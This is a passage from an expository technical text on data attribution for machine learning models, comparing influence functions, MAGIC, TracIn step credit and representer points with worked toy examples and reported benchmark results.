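More data nearly eliminates the first error. If each good example appears 100 times, the estimated shift is 0.0303 and the true shift is 0.0309. But the estimated influence is still about twice the true influence (−0.030 against −0.015), because removing the outlier still brings the test loss to zero.

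### Avoiding the full Hessian

With one parameter, H⁻¹ is just a division. With p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries. Koh and Liang's digit classifier, with 7,840 parameters, already has a Hessian of about 61 million entries, and inverting such a table takes time proportional to p³. They avoid building it. For each test point, they approximate the list of numbers H⁻¹ g_te by repeating the step

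v_new = g_te + (I − H) v_old

after scaling the loss so that no curvature exceeds 1. With a curvature of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, the step produces 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approaches 1/0.5 = 2. Each step needs only the product of H with one list of numbers, and a computer can find that product in about the time a gradient takes. After that, each training example needs only its own gradient and one multiplication with the finished list.

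Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of leave-one-out retraining. For a linear classifier of digits, the estimates closely matched the retraining results on the 500 examples with the largest estimates. For a small neural network, the correlation between estimated and actual effects on the top 100 examples was 0.86. Both tests used the most influential examples, whose effects are the easiest to see. For the network, Koh and Liang retrained from the finished parameters instead of a new random start, which turned out to affect the comparison.

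### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that removal is a small enough change for a linear approximation to be accurate. A deep network has many minima, and its developers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero. At that point the loss is almost flat in most directions and may curve downwards in some. Curvature near zero makes the estimate very large, and negative curvature can reverse its sign. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for their network. Damping keeps the estimate finite, but it also shrinks the estimated shift in flat directions, where retraining may move the parameters furthest.

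In 2021, Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that influence functions often failed to predict the result of retraining a deep network, and called the estimates fragile. Their accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the strength of regularization (a penalty on large parameters) and the test point. Another study that year also found low correlations between the estimates and the results of retraining. Many researchers then stopped comparing the estimates with retraining and instead judged them by how useful they were for finding deliberately mislabelled examples.

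A reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They argued that the estimates are fairly accurate, but for a quantity other than the effect of retraining. They split the gap between the two into five parts:

- the warm-start gap, between retraining from a random start and continuing from the trained parameters
- the proximity gap, caused by damping, which in effect penalises moving far from those parameters
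- the non-convergence gap, which arises because an unfinished model would change with further training even if nobody removed anything
- the linearization error, from following a straight line
- the solver error, from approximating H⁻¹.

To isolate the last two, they defined a modified training objective that already includes the other three. It keeps the model's predictions near their current values while unlearning one example:

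minimise (1/n) Σ D_j(θ) − (1/n) L(z_i; θ) + (λ/2) |θ − θ_s|²

Here θ_s is the vector of trained parameters, and D_j measures how far the prediction on training example j has moved from the trained model's prediction. For squared error, D_j is the squared distance between the two predictions. On the four-point line without damping, this objective gives a slope of 2, the same as retraining, so the error in the outlier's estimate comes entirely from linearization.

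In neural networks, the two solutions are far apart. Bae and colleagues removed random training examples from networks that classify handwritten digits and compared the influence-function estimates with three kinds of result. The table gives the Spearman correlation for each.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained parameters | Modified objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
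| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The last column shows that the calculation mostly works as an approximation to the modified objective. The near-zero values for retraining from scratch are weaker evidence than they look, because they rest on 20 removals per network. The effect of removing one random image is also usually much smaller than the chance variation between runs, so even a perfect estimate of the average effect could have scored close to zero.

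Bae and colleagues suggest that the modified objective is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. This is reasonable for deciding which examples to inspect, but the modified objective does not help determine whether the model would have behaved differently if it had been trained without a given example.

### Predictions that fade

The following year, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues gave a different diagnosis in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. They prove that the formula does not require a single minimum. If the curvature is nonzero in every direction, there is a point near the trained parameters where the gradient of the altered loss is zero, and the formula gives its approximate position. But retraining is not guaranteed to end there.

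They could not repair one assumption, that a small change in the data causes a proportionally small change in the parameters. They continued training a language model (BERT) and an image classifier from a saved point, with and without extra weight on 16 examples. The distance between the two runs' parameters grew exponentially with the accumulated learning rate, which did not happen in Kwok and colleagues' experiments.

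Schioppa and colleagues then reduced the weight of one training example at a time, keeping the batch order fixed. For BERT, the influence scores predicted the changes in test loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation soon dropped and then fluctuated around zero. For the image classifier, the correlation was never high and declined steadily. The researchers conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a short period of further training, but not the effect of retraining in general.

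They also tried a use that fits this limit. When the model got a test point wrong, they took the 50 strongest proponents of the wrong answer, relabelled them with the right answer, and trained for at most 50 more steps. With BERT, this corrected far more mistakes than relabelling random examples of the same class. With the image classifier, the success rate was only about 2 percent higher than with random relabelling.

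A 2025 result from Mlodozeniec and colleagues is more favourable to the formula. It uses the step-by-step rule given earlier for how an example's effect d on the parameters changes during training. In a valley, each step shrinks d by ηHd, and the example's own appearances add ηg_i/n per step on average. The two balance when d = H⁻¹ g_i / n, which is the shift that the influence function estimates. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this that allows many minima. It requires, among other conditions, that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, that the run settles into a local minimum, and that the example's gradient has no component along flat directions. If the run approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some directions, they expect the effect to grow without limit. In a small network that predicts a property of concrete, the correlation between influence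 functions and the step-by-step calculation reached about 0.9 late in training.

This is compatible with the fading that Schioppa and colleagues saw, because the theorem describes the end of a long training run and their networks were still changing. The theorem also covers only the response to a tiny change in an example's weight, which may not predict the effect of removing the example entirely, as the outlier shows.

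### Differentiating through the whole run

The step-by-step calculation applies the chain rule to the actual training run, so it does not require training to have reached a minimum of the loss. Following one example forward through the run gives its effect on every parameter, but a dataset of a million examples would need a million such calculations. Working backwards from one test loss gives the effect of every training example on that loss in a single calculation.

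The backward calculation keeps track of a quantity a_t, the rate at which the final test loss changes with the parameters at step t. It starts with the gradient of the test loss at the end of training. For each training step, from the last to the first, it does two things:

- It gives each example in that step's batch the score (η / |B|) ∇L(z_i; θ_t) · a_(t+1).
- It moves back one step with a_t = (I − η H_t) a_(t+1), where H_t is the Hessian of that batch's average loss.

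If an example appears in several batches, its scores add up.

For example, in the two-step run from the first section, the slope went from 0 to 0.25 on the batch with (1, 2) and (2, 4), then to 0.6375 on the batch with (3, 6) and the outlier. At (4, 8), the squared error has a gradient of −43.6. In the second batch, (3, 6) has a gradient of −15.75, so its score is 0.025 × (−15.75) × (−43.6) = +17.17. The average curvature of that batch is 17, so moving back one step multiplies −43.6 by 1 − 0.05 × 17 = 0.15. The last column of the table shows how the test loss changes when an example's weight is set to zero and the run is otherwise the same.

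| Example | Score from the backward pass | True effect of zero weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| (2, 4) | +1.31 | +1.32 |
| (3, 6) | +17.17 | +19.65 |
| (5, 1.2) | −0.27 | −0.27 |

The outlier is a strong opponent for the fully trained line but a very weak one here, because the slope was 0.25 at the only training step that used it, and that slope already fitted it almost perfectly. An influence function that assumes training has finished could not detect this.

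Ilyas and Engstrom built their method MAGIC on this idea. Going backwards through training requires the parameters from every step, and storing them all would take too much space for a large model. MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few of these states and recomputes the others as needed. For a run of T steps, it keeps about log T states at a time and performs about T log T extra steps. In practice, handling one test point takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model.

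### How well MAGIC predicts

The standard measure of such predictions is the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each, and record its loss on a test point. They also predict each loss by adding up the influence scores of the examples left out of the subset. The score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses across the subsets, usually averaged over many test points. Because the score uses only rankings, it ignores errors of scale. If we leave out the four-point line's examples one at a time, the influence function gets a perfect score of 1, although its estimate for the outlier is off by 28 percent.

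Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1 percent of the training data and kept everything else about the run fixed. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the actual losses in absolute terms, while those of the other methods were not of the right order of magnitude. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the other methods are designed to predict the average over many seeds and this test used one fixed run.

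Each of these tests removed a subset. One percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 photographs, so the result directly confirms only sums of 500 scores, but it also gives indirect evidence about individual scores. Chen and colleagues show that if the effects of examples added up, the ordinary correlation across random subsets would equal the correlation between the estimated and true effects of all the individual examples. A value near 0.96 would then mean that the scores are mostly right, especially for the largest effects, though the score for any particular photograph could still be badly wrong.

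MAGIC also depends on the smoothness condition described earlier. Many standard training procedures do not meet it, and finding a smooth variant can take work. A simple workaround, described by Ilyas and Engstrom, is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as a fixed starting point. This is consistent with Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks are most sensitive to disturbances at the very start of training. But the scores then leave out any effect the examples had during those first steps.

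### Many test points at once

The compute MAGIC needs grows with the number of test points, because each needs its own backward pass. For 500 test points, it takes as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a way for test points to share backward passes. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several test gradients returns the same weighted sum of their score lists.

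Suppose there are three training examples, and two test points have the score lists (4, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0). One pass on their sum gives (6, 3, 0). The first list is two thirds of this sum and the second is one third, so a single pass can recover both if the fractions are known. Chen and colleagues find the fractions with one additional forward pass through training. Real score lists are not exact multiples of each other, so the method measures several mixtures of them and approximates each list by the closest combination of those measurements.

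The researchers propose two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE is designed to reproduce all the scores as closely as possible, which favours test points with large scores. SPELL weights all test points about equally, which suits the linear datamodeling score. The table compares SPELL with random mixtures and with a separate pass for each of 500 test points, when 1 percent of the data is removed.

| Passes | Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyStories |
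|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Random mixtures | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | One pass per test point | 0.91 | 0.995 |

The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. With a tenth of the passes, SPELL keeps a little under 40 percent of the full score on both tasks. It beats the alternatives with the same number of passes, but it loses a lot of accuracy, and someone interested in only a few test points is better off running MAGIC on each.

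### Projected gradients for a 70-billion-parameter model

For the largest models, researchers still use the influence-function formula with the final parameters, and most of their work is on storage. To answer many queries quickly, a method has to store the gradient of every training example. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples, that would be about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ numbers.

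A common solution is random projection. The weights of a layer form a table, and so does the gradient for that layer. Multiplying this table on both sides by random matrices compresses it into a much smaller one, and the products between compressed gradients stay close to those between the originals. The method then replaces the Hessian with an approximation built from the compressed gradients themselves:

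I(z_i, z_te) ≈ g_teᵀ (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹ g_i

where G contains one compressed gradient per row. Larger compressed tables give better estimates, but the storage grows with their size and the curvature table grows with the square of it.

Li and colleagues' method, LoRIF, reduces both requirements. They noticed that a compressed gradient, written as a table, is often close to the product of one column of numbers and one row, so a 100 by 100 table can be stored as 200 numbers instead of 10,000. They also keep only the directions in which the gradients vary most and treat the curvature in all the others as equal to the damping constant. Both approximations lose some accuracy, but the savings allow much larger tables, which gain more accuracy than the approximations lose.

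On GPT2-small, LoRIF reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.34, compared with 0.31 for the older projection method LoGRA. EK-FAC, which recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries instead of storing them, scored 0.39 but took 20 hours to process queries that LoRIF processed in under five minutes. In the same tests, multiplying the compressed gradients directly, without using the Hessian to account for curvature, scored only 0.06.

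For the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus, LoRIF needed 1,335 gibibytes of storage and 14 minutes to score 1,000 queries against all 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, while LoGRA needed 1,815 gibibytes and 18 minutes. These examples did not include the far larger pretraining corpus. One extra training step on LoRIF's top-ranked examples raised the probability of the target text by 0.39 percent on average, compared with 0.18 percent for LoGRA's. Retraining a model of this size on many subsets takes too much compute, so the evidence that LoRIF's scores predict the results of retraining comes from GPT2-small.

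### Noise in the score

In November 2026, Vary and colleagues showed that the linear datamodeling score has its own sources of error. One is the variation between seeds, which lowers the measured correlation much more on some tasks than on others. The same method can therefore look much worse on one task than on another without being less accurate, and adding more subsets does not help. Tests like MAGIC's avoid this problem by holding all the randomness fixed.

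When the number of training runs is limited, training each subset with more seeds leaves fewer subsets. According to the paper's error bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as many runs with plain averaging, and four times as many with the noise correction described earlier.

The number of subsets introduces a bias too. With M subsets, the measured Spearman correlation differs from the true one by an average of

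3(τ − ρ) / (M + 1)

where ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ is the true Kendall's tau, which is usually closer to zero. If predictions and results follow bell curves, a true score of 0.48 comes out at about 0.44 on average with ten subsets. Averaging over thousands of test points does not remove this bias, because it has the same direction for most of them. After correcting for it, Vary and colleagues could match the accuracy of 96 subsets with only 32.

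The attribution methods are also noisy, since the same method gives different scores on different trained copies of the model. Averaging the scores over several copies usually raises the result, so a comparison between methods is fair only if each uses a similar number of copies. Vary and colleagues could predict the score of a large group of copies from as few as two, usually to within 0.01.

None of these corrections makes scores from different kinds of removal comparable. Vary and colleagues retrained on random halves of the data, so each CIFAR-10 run left out 25,000 photographs, while the MAGIC figures above come from leaving out 500. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the exact backward calculation scored 0.91 when they removed 1 percent of the photographs and 0.78 when they removed 5 percent.

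## Credit for training steps as a different meaning of influence

The methods in the previous section estimate the effect of removing an example, or something close to it. In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues proposed another definition with a method called TracIn, short for "tracing gradient descent influence". TracIn leaves the training set unchanged and defines an example's influence as the amount by which the test loss fell in the training steps that used it, regardless of what the model would have learned without it. This quantity is called step credit here because it can differ sharply from the effect of removal.

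### Adding up the falls in loss

The ideal definition assumes that each step trains on a single example:

C(z_i, z_te) = Σ [L(z_te; θ_t) − L(z_te; θ_(t+1))], summed over the steps t that used z_i

An example with positive credit is a proponent, and one with negative credit is an opponent. Every step belongs to exactly one example, and the loss after one step is the loss before the next. When one adds up the credits of all examples, the losses in between cancel:

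Σ C(z_i, z_te) = L(z_te; θ_0) − L(z_te; θ_T)

The credits therefore divide up the whole fall in test loss from the start of training to the end. Leave-one-out influences generally do not.

The table shows one training pass for the four-point line, with a starting slope of 0 and a learning rate of 0.02. The training loss is half the squared error, and the test loss is the squared error at (4, 8), which starts at 64. The last column shows how much higher the final test loss would be if training skipped that one step.

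| Example used | Slope after the step | Test loss after the step | Step credit | Effect of skipping the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.040 | 61.47 | +2.53 | +0.79 |
| (2, 4) | 0.197 | 52.02 | +9.44 | +3.40 |
| (3, 6) | 0.521 | 34.98 | +17.04 | +8.83 |
| (5, 1.2) | 0.381 | 41.95 | −6.97 | −6.97 |

The credits add up to 22.05, which is the fall from 64 to 41.95. For the outlier, credit and the effect of skipping agree because no step came after it. For the other examples, credit is roughly two to three times the effect of skipping, mainly because the outlier's step halves any difference in slope that earlier steps made.

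### From single steps to checkpoints

Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide one fall in loss among the members of a batch. Equal shares would give the same credit to examples that helped and examples that did harm, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out. Pruthi and colleagues instead treat the test loss as linear over one step, which gives each example its own share:

C(z_i, z_te) ≈ Σ (η_t / |B_t|) ∇L(z_i; θ_t) · ∇L(z_te; θ_t), summed over the steps whose batch contains z_i

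The product of the two gradients is positive when a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the test point. For the line, these approximate credits add up to 24.47 instead of 22.05, because the linear approximation doesn't account for how the loss flattens. Smaller steps reduce this error. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in test loss at each step.

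This formula still needs the parameters from every step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

Σ η_k ∇L(z_i; θ_k) · ∇L(z_te; θ_k), summed over the checkpoints k

The scores depend on which checkpoints are used. Checkpoints saved after the loss has levelled off add little because the gradients are tiny by then. In an image classifier trained with some wrong labels, the highest-scoring examples included more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more trucks at the 150th. Pruthi and colleagues think the network probably learned the classes at different times.

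Using checkpoints also changes what the score means. The ideal definition describes the steps taken in one actual run, but TracInCP scores every training example at every checkpoint, whether or not a nearby step used it. Pruthi and colleagues note that the result approximates the effect an example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint, so one can score an example that was never in the training set.

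In one application, they studied a classifier that sorts Wikipedia texts into 14 categories. It correctly labelled a text about Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain, as "office holder". The strongest opponents were texts about a poet and a pop singer who were also politicians, and a musician whose father was a politician, all labelled "artist". Training on such texts probably teaches the model to connect political words with artists. The researchers had first filtered out misclassified training examples, because their large gradients make them strong proponents or opponents of many test points.

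### When credit and removal disagree

Suppose a one-parameter model starts at θ = 0 and trains once on each of two identical examples. The training and test losses are both (θ − 1)² / 2, and the learning rate is 1. The first example has a gradient of −1, which moves θ to 1 and lowers the test loss from 1/2 to 0, so its credit is 1/2. The second has a gradient of 0, so its credit is 0. But removing either example would not change the final model, because the other would move θ to 1 by itself.

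The disagreement comes from how later steps change the effect of an earlier one. As in the backward calculation of the previous section, each later step multiplies that effect by I − ηH. Step credit leaves these factors out and uses the test gradient at step t instead of the final one. In the two-copy case the curvature is 1, so the factor is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, and the second copy erases the first one's effect. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an early text about quantum computing, which matters less to the finished model if many similar texts follow. Its step credit would stay the same, because later training does not change credit already assigned.

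Credit and removal can even have opposite signs. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the test target is 1, and the model trains first on an example with target 1 and then on one with target 3. The first step moves θ from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the test loss from 0.5 to 0.125, so the first example's credit is +0.375. The second step moves θ to 1.75, where the test loss is 0.281. Without the first example, θ would have ended at 1.5, with a test loss of 0.125. The first example is therefore a proponent by credit but an opponent by removal (−0.156), although it has the same target as the test point.

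Copies pose a problem for removal, which Pruthi and colleagues see as a reason to prefer credit. But step credit gives everything to one copy and nothing to the other. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts it as an advantage that duplicates can receive different scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute the difference to randomness in training and note that it can reach several orders of magnitude. Whether different scores make sense depends on the purpose. Someone reconstructing a run may want to know which copy had the effect, but someone paying for data should not set a price that depends on the shuffle. Averaged over both orders, each copy's credit is 1/4, which in this case is also its Shapley value. TracInCP gives identical copies identical scores.

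### Later uses and objections

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* provides another justification for step credit. It applies the Shapley value to each training step separately, and measures the quality of a subset of the batch by how much a step on that subset alone would lower the test loss. If the loss is linear over the step, an example's Shapley value is exactly its step credit. Using values of this kind, the researchers found that about 16 percent of the Pile, a large text collection for training language models, contributed negatively. Training without that data was faster and gave a better model. Credit can therefore be useful for choosing what to remove, but the test removed many examples together, so it does not confirm any single score.

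The same work found that general text contributed most early in training, while task-related text mattered more later. A total over the whole run doesn't show this change. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that one example's influence on another can change sign as a model learns, so large positive and negative credits could cancel in that total.

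In reinforcement learning, *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) uses TracIn because it is simple, relatively efficient and already common. Assigning credit over a short stretch of training also avoids the question of what data the learner would have collected next if it had been trained differently.

A more serious difficulty is that the usual formula assumes plain gradient descent. Pruthi and colleagues said other optimizers would need a different formula. Adam's running averages carry an example's gradient into later steps, so some of the example's direct effect occurs in steps that didn't use it. Adam also rescales each update by an amount that depends on the whole batch, which makes the update hard to divide among examples. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) raises this objection to the step-by-step Shapley calculation.

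Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much assuming the wrong optimizer matters for a related method, which estimates the effect of removing an example from one step. They trained models with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and compared the estimates with actual retraining. At the lowest learning rate tested for GPT-2, estimates from the formula for plain gradient descent had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the true effects, compared with 0.84 for a formula that followed AdamW. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.67.

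Deng and colleagues group TracIn with methods they judge by how well each predicts the effect of removing training data. *Integrated Influence* (2025) similarly objects that gradient similarity may be a poor proxy for influence. This criticism is fair when TracIn is used to predict the effect of removal, but not when it is used to measure credit, because the dot product of gradients directly approximates the change in loss at a training step.

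*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* instead tests whether a method ranks the documents that teach an invented fact above all others. On a task about made-up functions, standard TracIn found fewer than 35 percent of these documents. A layer-by-layer version found nearly all of them when it used the changed loss described earlier and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. These changes make TracIn a better search tool, but the test doesn't measure how far the loss fell in the original run or what removing a document would do.

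### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, divide up the finished model's output instead of the fall in loss. They treat everything before a network's last layer as a fixed calculation that turns each input x_i into a list of features f_i. The last layer multiplies the features by weights w to produce a class score. Its training must include a penalty λ|w|² on large weights, and must have reached a point where the gradient is zero:

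(1/n) Σ L′_i f_i + 2λw = 0

Here L′_i is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the model's score. Solving for w and multiplying by the test point's features gives

w · f_te = Σ α_i (f_i · f_te), with α_i = −L′_i / (2λn)

Each training example adds one term to the score, equal to its weight α_i times the similarity between its features and those of the test point. An example is excitatory if its term is positive and raises the score, and inhibitory if its term is negative and lowers it. If the features cannot be negative, as in many networks, the sign of α_i determines whether the example is excitatory or inhibitory.

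On the four-point line, the only feature is x. With squared error and λ = 0.25, the slope is 0.85 and the prediction at x = 4 is 3.4. Because λn is 1, each α_i equals the example's residual.

| Example | Weight α_i | Share of the prediction | Change in the prediction from including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.15 | +4.6 | +0.12 |
| (2, 4) | 2.30 | +18.4 | +0.51 |
| (3, 6) | 3.45 | +41.4 | +1.34 |
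| (5, 1.2) | −3.05 | −61.0 | −4.07 |

The shares add up to 3.4, but they greatly overstate the effect of removing an example. Removal deletes the example's term and also changes the slope, and therefore all the other weights. In a network, it could change the features too. The shares also depend heavily on the penalty. With λ one tenth as large, the prediction rises only to 3.48, but every share becomes about ten times as large.

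The decomposition can still help explain mistakes. Yeh and colleagues examined an animal classifier that misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory examples for the antelope class. These images contained antelopes but were labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. The researchers suggest that these labels trained the model to suppress "antelope" when it saw small antelopes next to something larger.

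The method is also fast. Yeh and colleagues take an already trained network and refit only its last layer, under the penalty, to reproduce the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10 this took about 7 seconds. Scoring all the training images for one test image then took 0.1 seconds on average, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. But the method can miss effects in earlier layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that some attacks on training data are visible only in a network's first layer.

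*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) connects this kind of decomposition with the training path by proving that, for a very small learning rate, a model's output is approximately its initial output plus a weighted sum over the training examples. The similarity in each term is the product of the model's gradients at the training and test inputs, summed along the training path. This version needs neither a penalty nor a finished last layer. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) makes the sum exact for steps of ordinary size by following the test gradient along the straight line between the parameters before and after each step. Applying the same technique to the loss in the two-copy case gives the first copy exactly 1/2, while the TracIn formula gives it 1.

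### Whether to call all of them influence

The two-copy case separates the three meanings. Representer points need a penalty, so the table assumes a small one for them.

| Score | Question | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step credit | How far did the test loss fall in the steps that used this example? | 1/2 | 0 |
| Representer value | How much of the finished model's output comes from this example's term? | half the output | half the output |
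| Leave-one-out influence | How would the test loss change without this example? | 0 | 0 |

There is a reasonable case for using the word "influence" for both credit for training steps and the effect of removing an example. A teacher can influence a pupil even if another teacher would have taught the same lesson, so everyday usage does not require that removal make a difference. Hammoudeh and Lowd define influence broadly, as an example's effect from some chosen perspective, and call TracIn's perspective "orthogonal" to the others. The two kinds of score also serve some of the same purposes, such as finding wrong labels. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, described earlier, Pruthi and colleagues also tried influence functions and representer points. The top fifth of each method's ranking contained less than half of the wrong labels, far fewer than the top fifth of TracIn's.

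The objection to calling step credit or a representer value "influence" is that a claim of strong influence suggests the model would have behaved differently without the example, which neither measure establishes. Using the same word for both meanings misleads researchers too. Panda and colleagues list TracIn among efficient ways to estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining. Rege also describes it as a method for estimating how a model would have changed without an example, but warns that papers in the field often disagree because they study different counterfactuals, not because their estimates are poor. He asks researchers to specify what they are changing, what happens to the later data, and which outcome they measure. Researchers who report step credit also have to say that the score describes a change during training, not a comparison with a model trained without the example.
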